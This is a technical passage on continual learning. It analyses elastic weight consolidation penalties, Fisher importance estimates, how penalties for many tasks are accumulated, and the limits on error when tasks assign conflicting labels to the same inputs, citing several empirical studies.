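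Wiest finds the same fault by asking what training on a new task should preserve. One possible answer is the loss on each old example. If the parameters change by a small vector δ, the loss on example n changes by about g_n · δ, where g_n is that loss's gradient. Squaring this change and averaging over the old examples gives δᵀMδ, where M is the average of g_n g_nᵀ. M is the observed-label Fisher matrix, before EWC discards its off-diagonal entries. On this reading, the matrix need not be justified as an estimate of curvature, because it follows from requiring that the old losses not change. But the loss on a well-fitted example is almost flat, so this requirement hardly restricts the parameters at first, even though later training can move them so far that they no longer fit the example.

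Wiest's alternative, Improved EWC (IEWC), penalises the distance by which an old output leaves the set of outputs with the same loss. To first order, this means dividing each example's contribution by s_n, the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the network's outputs:

F_i = average over old examples of g_{n,i}² / (s_n + τ)

In Wiest's main tests, the damping constant τ is 1% of the median s_n. Apart from damping, an example predicted with probability 0.99 now counts as much as one predicted with 0.9 if the parameters affect both outputs equally. The formula works for any differentiable loss, whereas reversing logits makes sense only in classification. An example whose gradient is exactly zero still contributes nothing, so IEWC would not protect task A in the perfectly fitted two-weight examples either.

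For the main comparison, Wiest chose λ on validation data before looking at any test results. One benchmark, ImageNet-R, divided 200 image classes into ten tasks for a pretrained vision transformer. The other, TRACE, had the language model Qwen2.5-3B learn three text tasks in every possible order. The final average scores were:

| Method | ImageNet-R | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 28.1% | 57.0% |
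| MAS | 46.0% | 56.5% |
| EWC, observed labels | 64.2% | 57.0% |
| EWC, sampled labels | 64.8% | 57.6% |
| IEWC | 66.2% | 56.9% |
| Joint training | 82.0% | 63.9% |

On ImageNet-R, IEWC beat observed-label EWC by 2.00 points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). On TRACE, no penalty improved noticeably on plain sequential training, so there was little gain for a better importance estimate to increase.

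Wiest also ran a broader study, which is weaker evidence because it reports the best configuration found for each method. The largest gain came in image segmentation, where the overlap between predicted and true regions was 9% with EWC, 31% with EWC-DR and 47% with IEWC. In forecasting and image generation, IEWC without extra weighting of the examples did slightly worse than EWC.

If EWC neglects examples the network fits well, it must give more weight to those it fits badly, and these include mislabelled ones. Wiest trained a small two-class network on data with 5% of the labels flipped. The flipped examples supplied 78% of the total importance under observed-label EWC and 5% under IEWC. A test on CIFAR-100 shows how this affects accuracy when a fraction of the training labels is wrong:

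| Method | No labels flipped | 10% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, observed labels | 56.2% | 51.3% | 27.7% |
| EWC-DR | 59.3% | 53.1% | 46.0% |
| IEWC | 59.8% | 56.4% | 53.2% |

These are again the best configurations found, but as the labels get worse, the gap between IEWC and EWC grows from under 4 points to more than 25, as Wiest's analysis predicts.

### What the diagonal leaves out

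Even perfect importance values would describe each parameter separately. In the earlier two-weight example, task A requires the output 1 for the input (1, 1), and the anchor is (0.5, 0.5). If task B instead requires the output 2 for (1, −1), the weights (1.5, −0.5) solve both tasks exactly.

With the full Fisher matrix, the penalty is (λ/2)(d₁ + d₂)², where d₁ and d₂ are the changes in the two weights. Moving to (1.5, −0.5) raises w₁ by 1 and lowers w₂ by 1, so the penalty is zero and training reaches the exact solution. The diagonal penalty is (λ/2)(d₁² + d₂²). With λ = 1 and half the squared error as task B's loss, training stops at (7/6, −1/6), where the model predicts 4/3 on task B instead of 2.

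The two weights sum to 1 throughout this move, so task A's output never changes. Plain gradient descent from the same anchor would have found the exact solution without forgetting task A. Here the diagonal penalty only prevents the model from learning task B, and a larger λ increases the error, since the prediction is 4/(2 + λ).

Measuring the error from keeping only the diagonal in a real network requires the full matrix, which is feasible only for very small networks. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, computed it for a small diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The diagonal's error relative to the full observed-label matrix was close to 1.0 at every noise level they checked, and replacing the matrix with zeros would give an error of exactly 1. This measure counts all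 entries equally, and off-diagonal entries vastly outnumber diagonal ones, so the result does not prove that the diagonal is useless as a penalty.

Wang and colleagues also found that the gradients of different examples point in nearly the same direction, especially at high noise levels. They therefore replaced the diagonal with a penalty on movement along the average gradient μ, which costs about as much to compute:

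(λ/2) c (μᵀ(θ − θ*))²

Here c is a single number estimated from the gradients. In the two-weight example, this penalty would equal the full penalty because task A has only one example.

Wang and colleagues tested the new penalty on image generation with ImageNet, split into 20 tasks of 50 classes. Training the new model to imitate the old one on generated images gave an average FID, a measure of image quality, of 69.0 (lower is better). Adding diagonal EWC raised this to 73.8, while adding the new penalty instead lowered it to 48.5. Without the imitation, diagonal EWC and the new penalty gave FIDs of 86.1 and 74.3, and on MNIST the new penalty was no better than the diagonal one. They conclude that EWC needs the tasks' solutions to overlap, which the imitation encourages.

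Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the diagonal Fisher estimate because their EWC agent for ten Atari games scored lower than ten separately trained networks. They trained a network on a single game, such as Breakout, and added random noise to its weights while it played. Noise that was larger on the weights estimated to be less important did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the diagonal Fisher does carry information about importance. They then confined the noise to weights estimated to have no effect on the output. If the estimate were accurate, this noise would have been harmless, but it lowered the score as much as the noise scaled by importance. They concluded that EWC underestimates how much some weights matter.

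### Combining the importances of many tasks

When training on a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues add a separate penalty for each of the first two, A and B, with its own anchor and importances. They note that the two penalties can also be merged, since a sum of quadratic functions is quadratic. Huszár objects that using both penalties counts the data from task A more than once. Training on task B already included the penalty for task A, so task B's anchor reflects both tasks, and a further penalty around task A's anchor counts A's data again.

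For example, suppose a single parameter estimates the average of the readings 0, 3 and 6, which arrive one at a time. Each reading has a loss of half the squared error and an importance of 1. The joint optimum is 3. After the first reading the parameter is 0, and after the second, with λ = 1, it is 1.5. Separate penalties around 0 and 1.5 then amount to one penalty of strength 2 around 0.75, so the third reading moves the parameter only to 2.5. In effect, the first reading has a weight of 1.5 and the second a weight of 0.5, instead of 1 each.

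Applying the Laplace approximation consistently gives a single penalty around the latest parameters, with the importances added up. Leaving out the original prior, the loss for task T is

L(θ) = L_T(θ) + ½ Σ_i (Σ_{t<T} λ_t F_{t,i}) (θ_i − θ*_{T−1,i})²

In the example, the single penalty has strength 2 and is centred at 1.5, and the third reading moves the parameter to 3, the joint optimum. Storage no longer grows with the number of tasks, because the method adds each new set of importances to a running sum. SI and MAS already summed importances and used one anchor at the latest parameters. For cases where old data may return, Huszár also derives separate penalties with corrected centres. The corrected centre for the second reading is 3, the value that reading would have given alone.

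Kirkpatrick et al. replied in 2018 in a letter whose title calls their penalty "empirically valid". But good results don't show that the penalty is unbiased, because Huszár had already pointed out that a larger λ for later tasks can partly offset the bias. Researchers who tune λ for every task may therefore never notice it.

Online EWC, which Schwarz, Czarnecki and colleagues introduced in *Progress & Compress* (2018), also keeps a single anchor but lets old importances fade. After task T, it updates the stored importance as

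F̃_{T,i} = γ F̃_{T−1,i} + F_{T,i}

and the next task's penalty is (λ/2) Σ_i F̃_{T,i} (θ_i − θ*_{T,i})². The decay factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 nothing fades, and the method is Huszár's single penalty with the same λ for every task. With γ = 0.9, a task's importances shrink to 35% of their original size after ten more tasks. If every task contributed the same F_i, the stored value could never exceed ten times F_i, whereas without decay it would grow indefinitely and eventually freeze the parameter.

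Decay allows this flexibility but reduces accuracy about earlier tasks. The flexibility matters most when later tasks contradict earlier ones. With γ = 0.5, the third reading in the example moves the parameter to 3.3, past the joint optimum and towards the newest data.

Better importance estimates, off-diagonal entries and consistent accumulation all make the penalty approximate the old tasks' losses more closely. Joint training, which uses the actual losses, scored almost 16 points above the best penalty on ImageNet-R, so better estimates could still help a great deal there. But no choice of importances can bring the summed loss below its value at the joint optimum, and that value is high when tasks require different outputs for the same inputs.

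## Why one parameter setting cannot fit conflicting maps

Once training ends, a network's parameters are fixed, and the network computes a single function, which gives one output per input. If task A labels an image "zero" and task B labels the same image "nine", the network gets that image wrong on at least one task, whatever its parameters are. How much error this causes over a whole task depends on how often such inputs occur.

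### How many errors are unavoidable

Suppose every input has one correct label in each task, y_A(x) in task A and y_B(x) in task B. Inputs occur with density p_A(x) in task A and p_B(x) in task B, and D is the set of inputs whose labels differ. A task's error rate is the probability of mislabelling an input from that task. For any function f,

error_A(f) + error_B(f) ≥ ∫_D min(p_A(x), p_B(x)) dx

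For each input x in D, f(x) can equal y_A(x) or y_B(x), but not both. The input adds p_A(x) to the summed error if f misses only A's label, p_B(x) if f misses only B's label, and p_A(x) + p_B(x) if f misses both. It therefore adds at least the smaller of the two densities. Inputs outside D add at least zero, so integrating over all inputs gives the bound.

A function attains the bound if it gives each input in D the label from the task in which that input is more common, and gives every other input the label on which the tasks agree. Answering at random can't beat the bound, because for any input in D the probabilities of giving A's label and B's label add up to at most 1.

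Applied to two MNIST tasks in a row, the bound gives:

| Change from task A to task B | Summed error, at least | Average accuracy, at most |
|---|---|---|
| New pixel shuffle, same labels | 0 | 100% |
| Zeros and nines swap labels | about 0.2 | about 90% |
| Every image gets a fresh random label | about 0.9 | about 55% |
| Every class gets a different label | 1 | 50% |

Complete overwriting also reaches these limits. A network that learns the swapped labels perfectly scores 100% on task B and about 80% on task A, an average of 90%. The average would be the same if the network kept the old labels, or if it applied the old labels to half of the zeros and nines and the new labels to the rest. When both tasks draw on the same inputs equally often, average accuracy can't distinguish between these outcomes.

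If K tasks share all their inputs and no two give any input the same label, a single function f can match at most one of the K labels on each input. Its accuracies on the K tasks therefore sum to at most 1, so they average at most 1/K. For example, ten digit-classification tasks could each shift the ten labels by a different number of places. No single function could average more than 10% across these tasks, which is the accuracy of random guessing.

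### Outputs that are numbers or probabilities

Accuracy depends only on a classifier's top choice, but training minimises a loss, and a network can lower its loss by hedging. For regression with half the squared error as the loss, Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, derives the smallest possible sum:

min over f of L_A(f) + L_B(f) = ½ ∫ w(x) d(x)² dx

Here d(x) is the difference between the two tasks' targets for input x. The weight w(x) is 1 / (1/p_A(x) + 1/p_B(x)), or zero if x never occurs in one of the tasks. The best output for each input is the average of the two targets, weighted by how often the input occurs in each task. If both tasks consist of the same single input, and A requires 1 while B requires 0, the best output is 0.5 and the summed loss is 0.25. Störk trained a small deep network jointly on two conflicting sine tasks. The minimum loss under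 the formula was 0.50, and the network reached 0.60. When the two tasks' inputs hardly overlapped, the minimum fell to 0.001 and the network reached 0.009.

Classifiers usually output a probability for each label, and the labels themselves may be uncertain. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats deterministic labels as the special case in which the distribution of labels for an input puts all its weight on one of them. For a given input, write a for task A's distribution of labels, b for task B's, and q for the network's prediction. The expected log loss on task A is the entropy H(a), which even a perfect model of task A incurs, plus an excess:

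KL(a‖q) = Σ_y a(y) ln(a(y) / q(y))

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if q equals a and positive otherwise. Suppose the input is equally common in both tasks and both tasks count equally. With m = ½(a + b) for the average of the two distributions, the mean excess splits into

½ KL(a‖q) + ½ KL(b‖q) = ½ KL(a‖m) + ½ KL(b‖m) + KL(m‖q)

Only the last term depends on the prediction, and it vanishes when q = m. The best single predictor is therefore the average of the two distributions. The excess that remains is their Jensen-Shannon divergence, which, as *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) explains, is also the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

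JSD(a, b) = H(m) − ½ H(a) − ½ H(b)

If an input's label is always "zero" in task A and always "nine" in task B, H(a) and H(b) are zero and m gives each label a probability of one half. The excess for that input is then ln 2, or about 0.69. Swapping zeros and nines affects a fifth of the images, so the excess averages about 0.14 over all images.

Milder changes increase the loss less, and some do not reduce accuracy. Suppose that 90% of the emails with a certain wording are spam in task A and 60% are in task B. The best single prediction is 75%, with an excess log loss of 0.063. "Spam" is still the best label in both tasks, so a classifier that only has to choose a label loses no accuracy. Concept shift on shared inputs therefore always increases the log loss of a model that predicts probabilities, but it lowers the achievable accuracy only if the best label changes.

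Störk generalises the result to any number of tasks and to inputs that are more common in one task than in another, where the best predictor is a weighted average. With equally weighted tasks, the smallest possible average excess is the conditional mutual information I(task; label | input), which measures how much information the label adds about the task once the input is known. It is zero if the tasks give the same labels to the inputs they share, or if the input alone identifies the task, as the pixel shuffle practically does in Permuted MNIST. If K tasks have the same inputs and no two ever give an input the same label, it is ln K.

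### What size, training and stored data can change

None of these proofs restricts f, so the bounds hold for networks of any width or depth and for any optimiser. Störk uses this to divide a model's loss into three parts. Incompatibility is the minimum for any single predictor, capacity is the extra loss of the best model of the given size and type, and control is whatever the training procedure adds to that. Störk then built three sequences of linear regression tasks to isolate these parts:

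| Test | Incompatibility | Capacity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting tasks, full replay | 12.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks with separate inputs, only 12 features | 0 | 5.35 | 0 |
| Mixed tasks, plain sequential training | 5.42 | 0 | 4.04 |

Doubling the number of features from 12 to 24 removed the capacity part. Changing the training procedure, even to full replay, did not change it. In another run, a better training procedure cut the control part from 4.65 to 2.15 but did not change the incompatibility.

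Replay can't lower the incompatibility because it gives the network both sets of labels. If an image is labeled "zero" in the stored data and "nine" in the new data, the network can do no better than split its probability between the two. Störk confirmed numerically that full replay converges to the joint optimum and leaves each task with exactly its share of the unavoidable loss. Stored data could help more if the model also used them at test time, for example by looking up the most recent labels, but those labels would then be a context signal as well as training data.

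Even a perfect penalty has the same limit. Nair, Eryilmaz and Liu (2026), in *PMF-CL*, drop the assumption that the tasks share a best solution. They point out that zero forgetting is then impossible in general, so they aim for a Pareto-optimal setting, where improving one task would make another worse. For linear regression, their algorithm reaches the same solution as joint training, in any task order. It stores a matrix with one entry per pair of parameters, and this storage stops growing however many tasks follow. The algorithm is in effect a quadratic penalty with the full curvature matrix and consistently accumulated importances.

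The readings 0, 3 and 6 from the previous section are a small example of such a conflict, since a single parameter has to produce three different outputs. The correctly accumulated penalty moved the parameter to 3, which minimizes the summed loss, but that minimum is still ½ × 9 + 0 + ½ × 9 = 9.

Incompatibility may explain very little of the forgetting seen in practice. Störk trained small add-on modules for two language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, on four domains of text in turn. Forgetting averaged 0.164 nats per token for the smaller model and 0.399 for the larger (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). A classifier could identify the domain from the text almost perfectly, and its log loss of 0.0048 nats per token is an upper limit on the incompatibility. Some predictor could therefore have avoided at least 97% of the forgetting, though not necessarily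 these modules. On a related measure, training the modules on all four domains together still left 60% of the smaller model's forgetting and 40% of the larger model's.

### The assumption of a shared solution

Many continual-learning methods assume that some parameter setting fits everything the model has seen. *Task Agnostic Continual Learning via Meta Learning* (He, Sygnowski et al., 2019) states this assumption explicitly as a requirement that, at any time t, some parameters θ_t predict all earlier observations accurately. According to the paper, the assumption fails when the correct output is y = f(x, c), where c is a hidden context, because the same x can then require different outputs at different times. No single θ fits both outputs, and the paper concludes that the model can't avoid catastrophic forgetting without inferring c.

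Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, turn the assumption into a formal condition, which they call the "Shared Multitask Model". Let G_t be the set of all parameter settings that minimise task t's loss. The condition is that G_1, …, G_T have at least one setting in common. Their ideal learner starts with all possible settings, K_0, and after each task keeps only the best of those that remain:

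K_t = the settings in K_{t−1} with the lowest loss on task t

Under the condition, K_t is exactly the set of settings that are optimal for all tasks so far, so the learner never forgets. Peng and colleagues also prove that joint training finds the same set whatever positive weights it gives the tasks. A setting that minimises every loss separately also minimises any weighted sum of them.

If the tasks have no shared minimiser, meaning no parameter setting that minimises the loss on both, the weight given to each task determines which one the network performs worse on. Even the ideal learner can fail, because after task 1 it considers only settings that are perfect for task 1. If task 2 changes the label of every input, all of these settings get every task 2 input wrong. Tasks can also lack a shared minimiser when their maps don't conflict, for example because the network is too small to represent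 both.

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*, allow approximate solutions. They fix a criterion, such as an average loss of at most ε, and define SAT_t as the set of parameter settings that meet it on task t. After each task, an optimal learner's parameters must lie in the intersection of all the sets so far. If each task tolerates an error rate of ε, the error bound above implies that the intersection of two tasks' sets is empty whenever 2ε is less than ∫_D min(p_A(x), p_B(x)) dx. For the swap of zeros and nines, the intersection is empty at any tolerance below about 10%.

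Knoblauch and colleagues prove that optimal continual learning is at least as hard as deciding whether two such sets intersect. They conclude that it is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. This result concerns the worst case. Their own example, a linear model with bounded errors, doesn't illustrate it well, because the sets there are defined by linear inequalities and linear programming can efficiently check whether they intersect.

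Knoblauch and colleagues' other main result is that, under mild conditions, an optimal learner needs "perfect memory", meaning it must be able to reconstruct at least one representative of every group of equally good solutions that the earlier tasks haven't ruled out. They think this is why replay tends to beat penalties. A penalty stores much less and relies on a strong assumption about where and how the tasks' solution sets overlap.

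*Effect of Spherical Parameter Space on Number of Non-Forgetting Tasks* (2026) also represents each task's low-loss region as a ball around a randomly placed optimum on a sphere. Larger balls are more likely to overlap. When deterministic labels conflict, the regions can grow large enough to meet only if we tolerate more error.

### A solution nearby, out of reach or missing

When a penalty fails, the cause may be that it missed a shared solution or that no such solution exists.

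EWC works most easily when the tasks share a solution near the anchor. Störk shows that a linear model with fixed features can learn task B perfectly without forgetting task A if and only if the two tasks' solutions differ only in directions that task A's inputs never activate. The earlier example in which task A used only θ₁ and task B used only θ₂ meets this condition, and EWC solved both tasks.

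A shared solution can also exist but be hard to reach. In the two-weight example, the diagonal penalty missed the shared solution, while the full matrix led directly to it. Limited memory can be another obstacle. *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, 2022) constructs problems in which a single rule fits all the tasks perfectly, but a learner that sees each task once still needs memory proportional to the number of tasks.

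In a simplified version of their construction, each early task contains only positive examples from its own region of the input space. The last task presents many negative examples from one of those regions. Because that region isn't known in advance, the learner must store either the positive examples from every region or a great deal about the negative ones. EWC with a single accumulated penalty stores a fixed number of values, so it must fail on a long enough sequence of such tasks. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that reduces the memory needed to nearly what a single task requires by making multiple passes over the tasks, and the number of passes grows only logarithmically with the number of tasks.

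Joint training solves Split MNIST, but EWC without task labels does not. *Context Channel Capacity* (Cheng, 2026) compared methods on this benchmark without any context signal and measured a final accuracy of 18.9% for EWC and 85.9% for replay. Forgetting was 12.5 points with replay and 97.1 with plain training, which contradicts the paper's own theorem that forgetting is maximal whenever a model has no context signal. The proof assumes that parameters suited to one task perform at chance level on the others, which rules out a shared solution.

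If joint training also does badly, the network may be too small or poorly trained, or the tasks may give the same inputs different labels. The next step is to try a larger network and check for conflicting labels.

When the labels conflict and nothing in the input identifies the task, no single parameter setting can fit both tasks. The penalty's strength λ then determines how the error is divided between the old task and the new one.

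## What the penalty does when two maps conflict

A model with one parameter is enough to show how λ divides the error between two conflicting tasks. The model computes y = θx for inputs whose mean square is 1. Both tasks have the same inputs, but the correct output is x in task A and −x in task B, so task A needs θ = 1 and task B needs θ = −1. With half the mean squared error as the loss, task A's loss is ½(θ − 1)² and task B's is ½(θ + 1)².

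Training on task A leaves the anchor at θ = 1. The Fisher information is the average of x², which is 1, so during task B EWC minimises

½(θ + 1)² + (λ/2)(θ − 1)²

The penalty's gradient is zero at the anchor, so the penalty does not affect the first step towards −1. Its gradient then grows with the distance from the anchor, until it cancels the gradient of the new task's loss at θ = (λ − 1)/(λ + 1).

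| λ | Final θ | Loss on old task A | Loss on new task B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 1.64 |

For any λ, the old task's loss is 2/(1 + λ)² and the new task's is 2λ²/(1 + λ)². The square roots of these losses add up to √2, so changing λ can lower the loss on one task only by raising it on the other.

The sum is smallest at λ = 1, which gives the joint optimum, θ = 0. The model then predicts zero for every input. An untrained model that starts at θ = 0 has the same losses, so the best compromise between these tasks is no better than learning neither.

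A poor approximation cannot explain this failure, because with λ = 1 the penalty equals task A's loss everywhere. That loss is exactly quadratic, and with one parameter the Fisher matrix has no off-diagonal entries to drop.

Suppose only the sign of the output counts, as in a two-class problem. When λ is below 1, θ is negative, and the model gets all of task B right and all of task A wrong. When λ is above 1, the reverse happens. The average accuracy is 50% in both cases, so it doesn't show the effect of λ.

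*Affect and Effect* (2026), which examines penalties such as EWC for recognising emotions from brain recordings, describes a similar limit. When later tasks need conflicting parameter updates, tuning the penalty's strength can favour the old tasks or the new ones but cannot resolve the conflict. But conflicting updates are more common than conflicting maps. In the earlier two-weight example, task A raised w₁ and task B lowered it, yet one setting of the weights solved both tasks.

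### Why an accurate penalty resists the new task

The same thing happens in larger models because of what the Fisher information measures. For a small parameter change δ, the full Fisher penalty averages the squared changes in log-probability that δ causes on the old inputs. With g(x, y) again for the gradient of log p(y | x, θ) at the anchor, it is

(λ/2) δᵀFδ = (λ/2) × average of (g(x, y)·δ)²

The penalty is an average of squares, so it is zero only if every square is zero. A change to the weights therefore goes unpenalized only if, to first order, it leaves the probability of every label on every old input unchanged.

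A conflicting task requires the network to change its outputs on old inputs, which the penalty discourages. If the network labels an image "zero" and task B labels it "nine", every step that reduces task B's loss on that image must change the network's predicted probabilities for it, and so raises the penalty. Better importance estimates only make the penalty track these changes more accurately. Under input shift, the network may be able to change its outputs on new inputs without changing its outputs on the old ones.

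Some parameter changes don't increase the loss on task A because they don't affect predictions at all. In a softmax classifier, for example, adding the same constant to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged, so the network can raise all the biases of its last layer equally without changing its predictions. Such changes can't help with task B, which requires different probabilities.

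For a linear model with squared error, the relation is exact. The full Fisher penalty equals λ/2 times the average squared change in the old outputs. If both tasks use the same inputs equally often, the model can reach the best output for each input, which is

(new target + λ × old target) / (1 + λ)

The one-parameter result is a special case, with targets −x and x.

In classifiers, the quadratic penalty can be far too weak away from the anchor. The earlier logistic classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.99, which corresponds to a score of z = 4.6 and a Fisher information of 0.0099. Suppose this score is for a single image from task A, and task B gives that image the other label. The joint optimum is z = 0, where each label has a probability of one half.

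EWC with λ = 1 instead ends at about z = −2.6, where task A's label has a probability of only 7%. Task A's actual loss there is 2.6, but the penalty is only 0.25, because the loss curves much less at the confident anchor than it does around z = 0. EWC needs a λ of about 11 to reach the joint optimum, or about 1,100 with the observed-label Fisher. At λ = 1, EWC can therefore look much like plain overwriting when a confident classifier is trained on new labels. Raising λ corrects this bias towards the new task, but it only changes how the probability is split between the two labels.

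### Similar inputs with different outputs

Tasks can also nearly conflict, when similar inputs need unrelated outputs. In *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, Hiratani (2024) analyses varying degrees of conflict with a linear model in which input similarity and output similarity vary separately.

Each example starts from N_s hidden random numbers, s. A matrix M turns them into an input with N_x components, x = Ms, and a matrix R turns them into the correct output, Rs. The network receives only x and learns weights W so that Wx matches Rs. For task B, a random subset of the entries in M and R keep their task A values, and the rest are redrawn at random. The feature similarity ρa is the correlation between the two tasks' M matrices, and the readout similarity ρb is the correlation between their R matrices. Shuffling pixels resembles ρa = 0 and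 ρb = 1, because the inputs are new but the outputs are familiar. When ρa = 1 and ρb = 0, the same inputs require new outputs unrelated to those of task A.

Hiratani scales the errors so that an untrained network has an error of 1 on each task, and defines two scores:

- Transfer is 1 minus the error on task B after training on task A only.
- Retention is 1 minus the error on task A after training on task B.

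For plain gradient descent, when N_s is much smaller than N_x, the average scores are

transfer = ρa(2ρb − ρa)

retention = 1 − ρa²(ρa² − 2ρaρb + 1)

| Feature similarity ρa | Readout similarity ρb | Transfer | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.81 | −0.47 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

With identical inputs and unrelated outputs, both scores are −1, so the network's error is 2, twice that of an untrained network. An untrained network outputs zero, so its error comes only from missing the correct output, while the trained network also adds an unrelated output. Hiratani leaves out negative similarities, where transfer fails for obvious reasons. The one-parameter example has a negative output similarity, with ρa = 1 and ρb = −1. The formulas give −3 for both scores, which agrees with the example, since task A's loss after overwriting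 is 2, four times the 0.5 of an untrained model.

Feature similarity can therefore help or harm, depending on the readout. For a fixed ρb, transfer rises with ρa until the two are equal and then falls, because familiar inputs produce large outputs whether or not those outputs are right. When the readouts are identical, the loss of retention is ρa²(1 − ρa)², the same curve that Goldfarb and colleagues found for rotated inputs, with the most forgetting at medium similarity. According to Hiratani's formula, this peak appears only if ρb is above about 0.94. Below that, forgetting always increases with feature similarity.

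### Where the full Fisher penalty stops working

In this model the maps conflict only at ρa = 1. Each task's inputs occupy a small subspace of the N_x dimensions, and for any ρa below 1 the two subspaces almost surely share only the zero input. The tasks in the fourth row of the table, with ρa = 0.9 and ρb = 0, are therefore compatible, although plain training on task B leaves the network worse on task A than an untrained network.

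The full Fisher penalty can solve such pairs. It lets the network fit task B through the part of task B's inputs that lies outside task A's subspace. Hiratani shows that retention then falls short of 1 only by a term of order

N_s / (N_x(1 − ρa²))

Retention is thus nearly perfect if N_s is much smaller than N_x(1 − ρa²), whatever the readout similarity. Hiratani's simulations used 30 hidden numbers (N_s) and 3,000 input components (N_x), so the ratio of N_s to N_x(1 − ρa²) is 0.05 at ρa = 0.9 and 0.5 at ρa = 0.99, and it grows without limit as ρa approaches 1. When the inputs coincide, task B's inputs lie entirely within the old subspace, and the guarantee no longer holds.

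The role of λ changes at the same point. For ρa below 1, Hiratani finds that the final weights do not depend on λ at all, as long as it is not zero. The penalty and task B's loss can both reach zero, so their relative weight does not matter. At ρa = 1, the final outputs are the weighted average derived above, and λ determines everything. If the network learned task A without a penalty, retention is

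1 − 2(1 − ρb)/(1 + λ)²

The same weighted average leaves an error of 2(1 − ρb)λ²/(1 + λ)² on task B. For unrelated readouts, the scores are:

| λ | Transfer | Retention | Error on task B after learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | −1 | 0.98 | 1.62 |

With λ = 9, retention is almost perfect, but the network does worse on task B than an untrained one. The transfer score doesn't reflect this because Hiratani measures it before training on task B begins. A completely frozen network would have the same transfer score, −1, and a retention of 1.

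Hiratani concludes that the full Fisher penalty improves retention regardless of task similarity and without reducing transfer. The measured scores support this, but they leave out the error on task B, so they cannot show intransigence, the failure to learn a new task. This omission doesn't matter when ρa is well below 1, because the network also learns task B, but when the inputs are identical, all the harm the penalty does is in that error.

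In Hiratani's model, EWC's diagonal approximation does much worse than the full matrix because it also restricts directions that task A's inputs do not occupy. Each diagonal entry is a sum of N_s squared random numbers and averages 1. With 30 hidden numbers, the entries are fairly similar, so the diagonal penalty is close to a uniform one and loses most of the full matrix's benefit. The diagonal penalty also makes retention sensitive to both λ and task similarity, even for tasks that have a joint optimum.

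### Remapping the outputs of MNIST digits

Hiratani tested the predictions on MNIST images with a network of one hidden layer of 1,500 units. The network had to output ten numbers that encode the digit, rather than ten class probabilities. To compute these numbers, Hiratani wrote the digit in four-bit binary (nine is 1001), subtracted ½ from each bit, and multiplied the result by a random 10 × 4 matrix. For the second task, Hiratani replaced some of the matrix entries, which changed the correct outputs for the same images, and shuffled some of the pixels. The network trained for 100 passes through the data on the first task, and Hiratani measured how well it retained that task after 10 passes on the second.

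When the images stayed the same and the output matrix was entirely new, transfer and retention both fell below zero. When all the pixels were permuted and the output matrix stayed the same, retention was high and transfer was about zero. Both results match the linear theory. Plain training forgot more when the tasks truly conflicted, with the same images but different output codes, than when the pixels were permuted. Hiratani therefore considers permuted images a relatively harmless kind of task change and recommends testing continual-learning methods on a wider range of benchmarks.

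The penalties did not follow the theory as closely. Hiratani replaced the full Fisher matrix with an approximation that treats each layer separately but keeps the relations between weights in the same layer. This layer-wise version consistently beat the uniform penalty. The diagonal version came much closer to the layer-wise version than the linear model predicts, and was slightly better when both did poorly. Hiratani suggests that this is because hidden units are inactive for many inputs, which leaves many diagonal entries near zero and lets the corresponding weights change with little penalty.

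The diagonal approximation may lose more information in other networks. Moser, Anwar and colleagues (2026) show in *Layers Matter* that forgetting depends on the largest curvature in each layer, which the diagonal values do not determine. Two layers with the same average Fisher value can differ in their largest curvature by a factor as large as the layer's width.

### Different outputs from separate heads

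Other studies of task similarity give the network a separate output head for each task, which removes the conflict. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) gives an example of tasks with similar features and different readouts. The first task is to tell odd digits from even ones, and the second is to tell digits up to 4 from larger ones. A network with a single yes-or-no output and no task label would face a conflict, because the answer for a 3 is yes when the task is to detect odd digits and no when it is to detect digits larger than 4.

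In Lee and colleagues' setup, a "teacher" network generates the correct outputs for each task, and a "student" network learns from the two teachers in turn. They derived equations for the student's error during training without a penalty. In the simplest case, each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two, so the student can represent both teachers perfectly. Even so, it forgot most when the teachers' input weights were moderately similar. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student can easily devote separate units to very different teachers but has more difficulty separating moderately similar ones.

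The new task could suffer as well. After the switch, students whose two teachers were similar improved faster at first but then got stuck at a higher error, although the same student would have learned the second teacher easily starting from random weights. This intransigence occurred without any penalty, because of where the first task had left the parameters.

Lee and colleagues used wider networks and separately varied how similar two tasks were in their features and in their readouts. Peak forgetting during training was lowest when the features were unrelated and the readouts identical, as in a pixel shuffle. Forgetting at the end of training was lowest when the two tasks were the same. A ranking of task pairs by difficulty can therefore depend on when the experimenter measures forgetting.

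Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, compare single-head and multi-head outputs in one theory of wide, deep networks. With a single head, the similarity of the tasks' relevant features and the similarity of their rules predict much of the behaviour. With separate heads, forgetting is milder, but when tasks are dissimilar enough, the network abruptly shifts to retaining the old tasks perfectly and failing completely to generalise on the new one. A high retention score can therefore hide failure on the new task even when the tasks do not conflict and no penalty restricts parameter changes.

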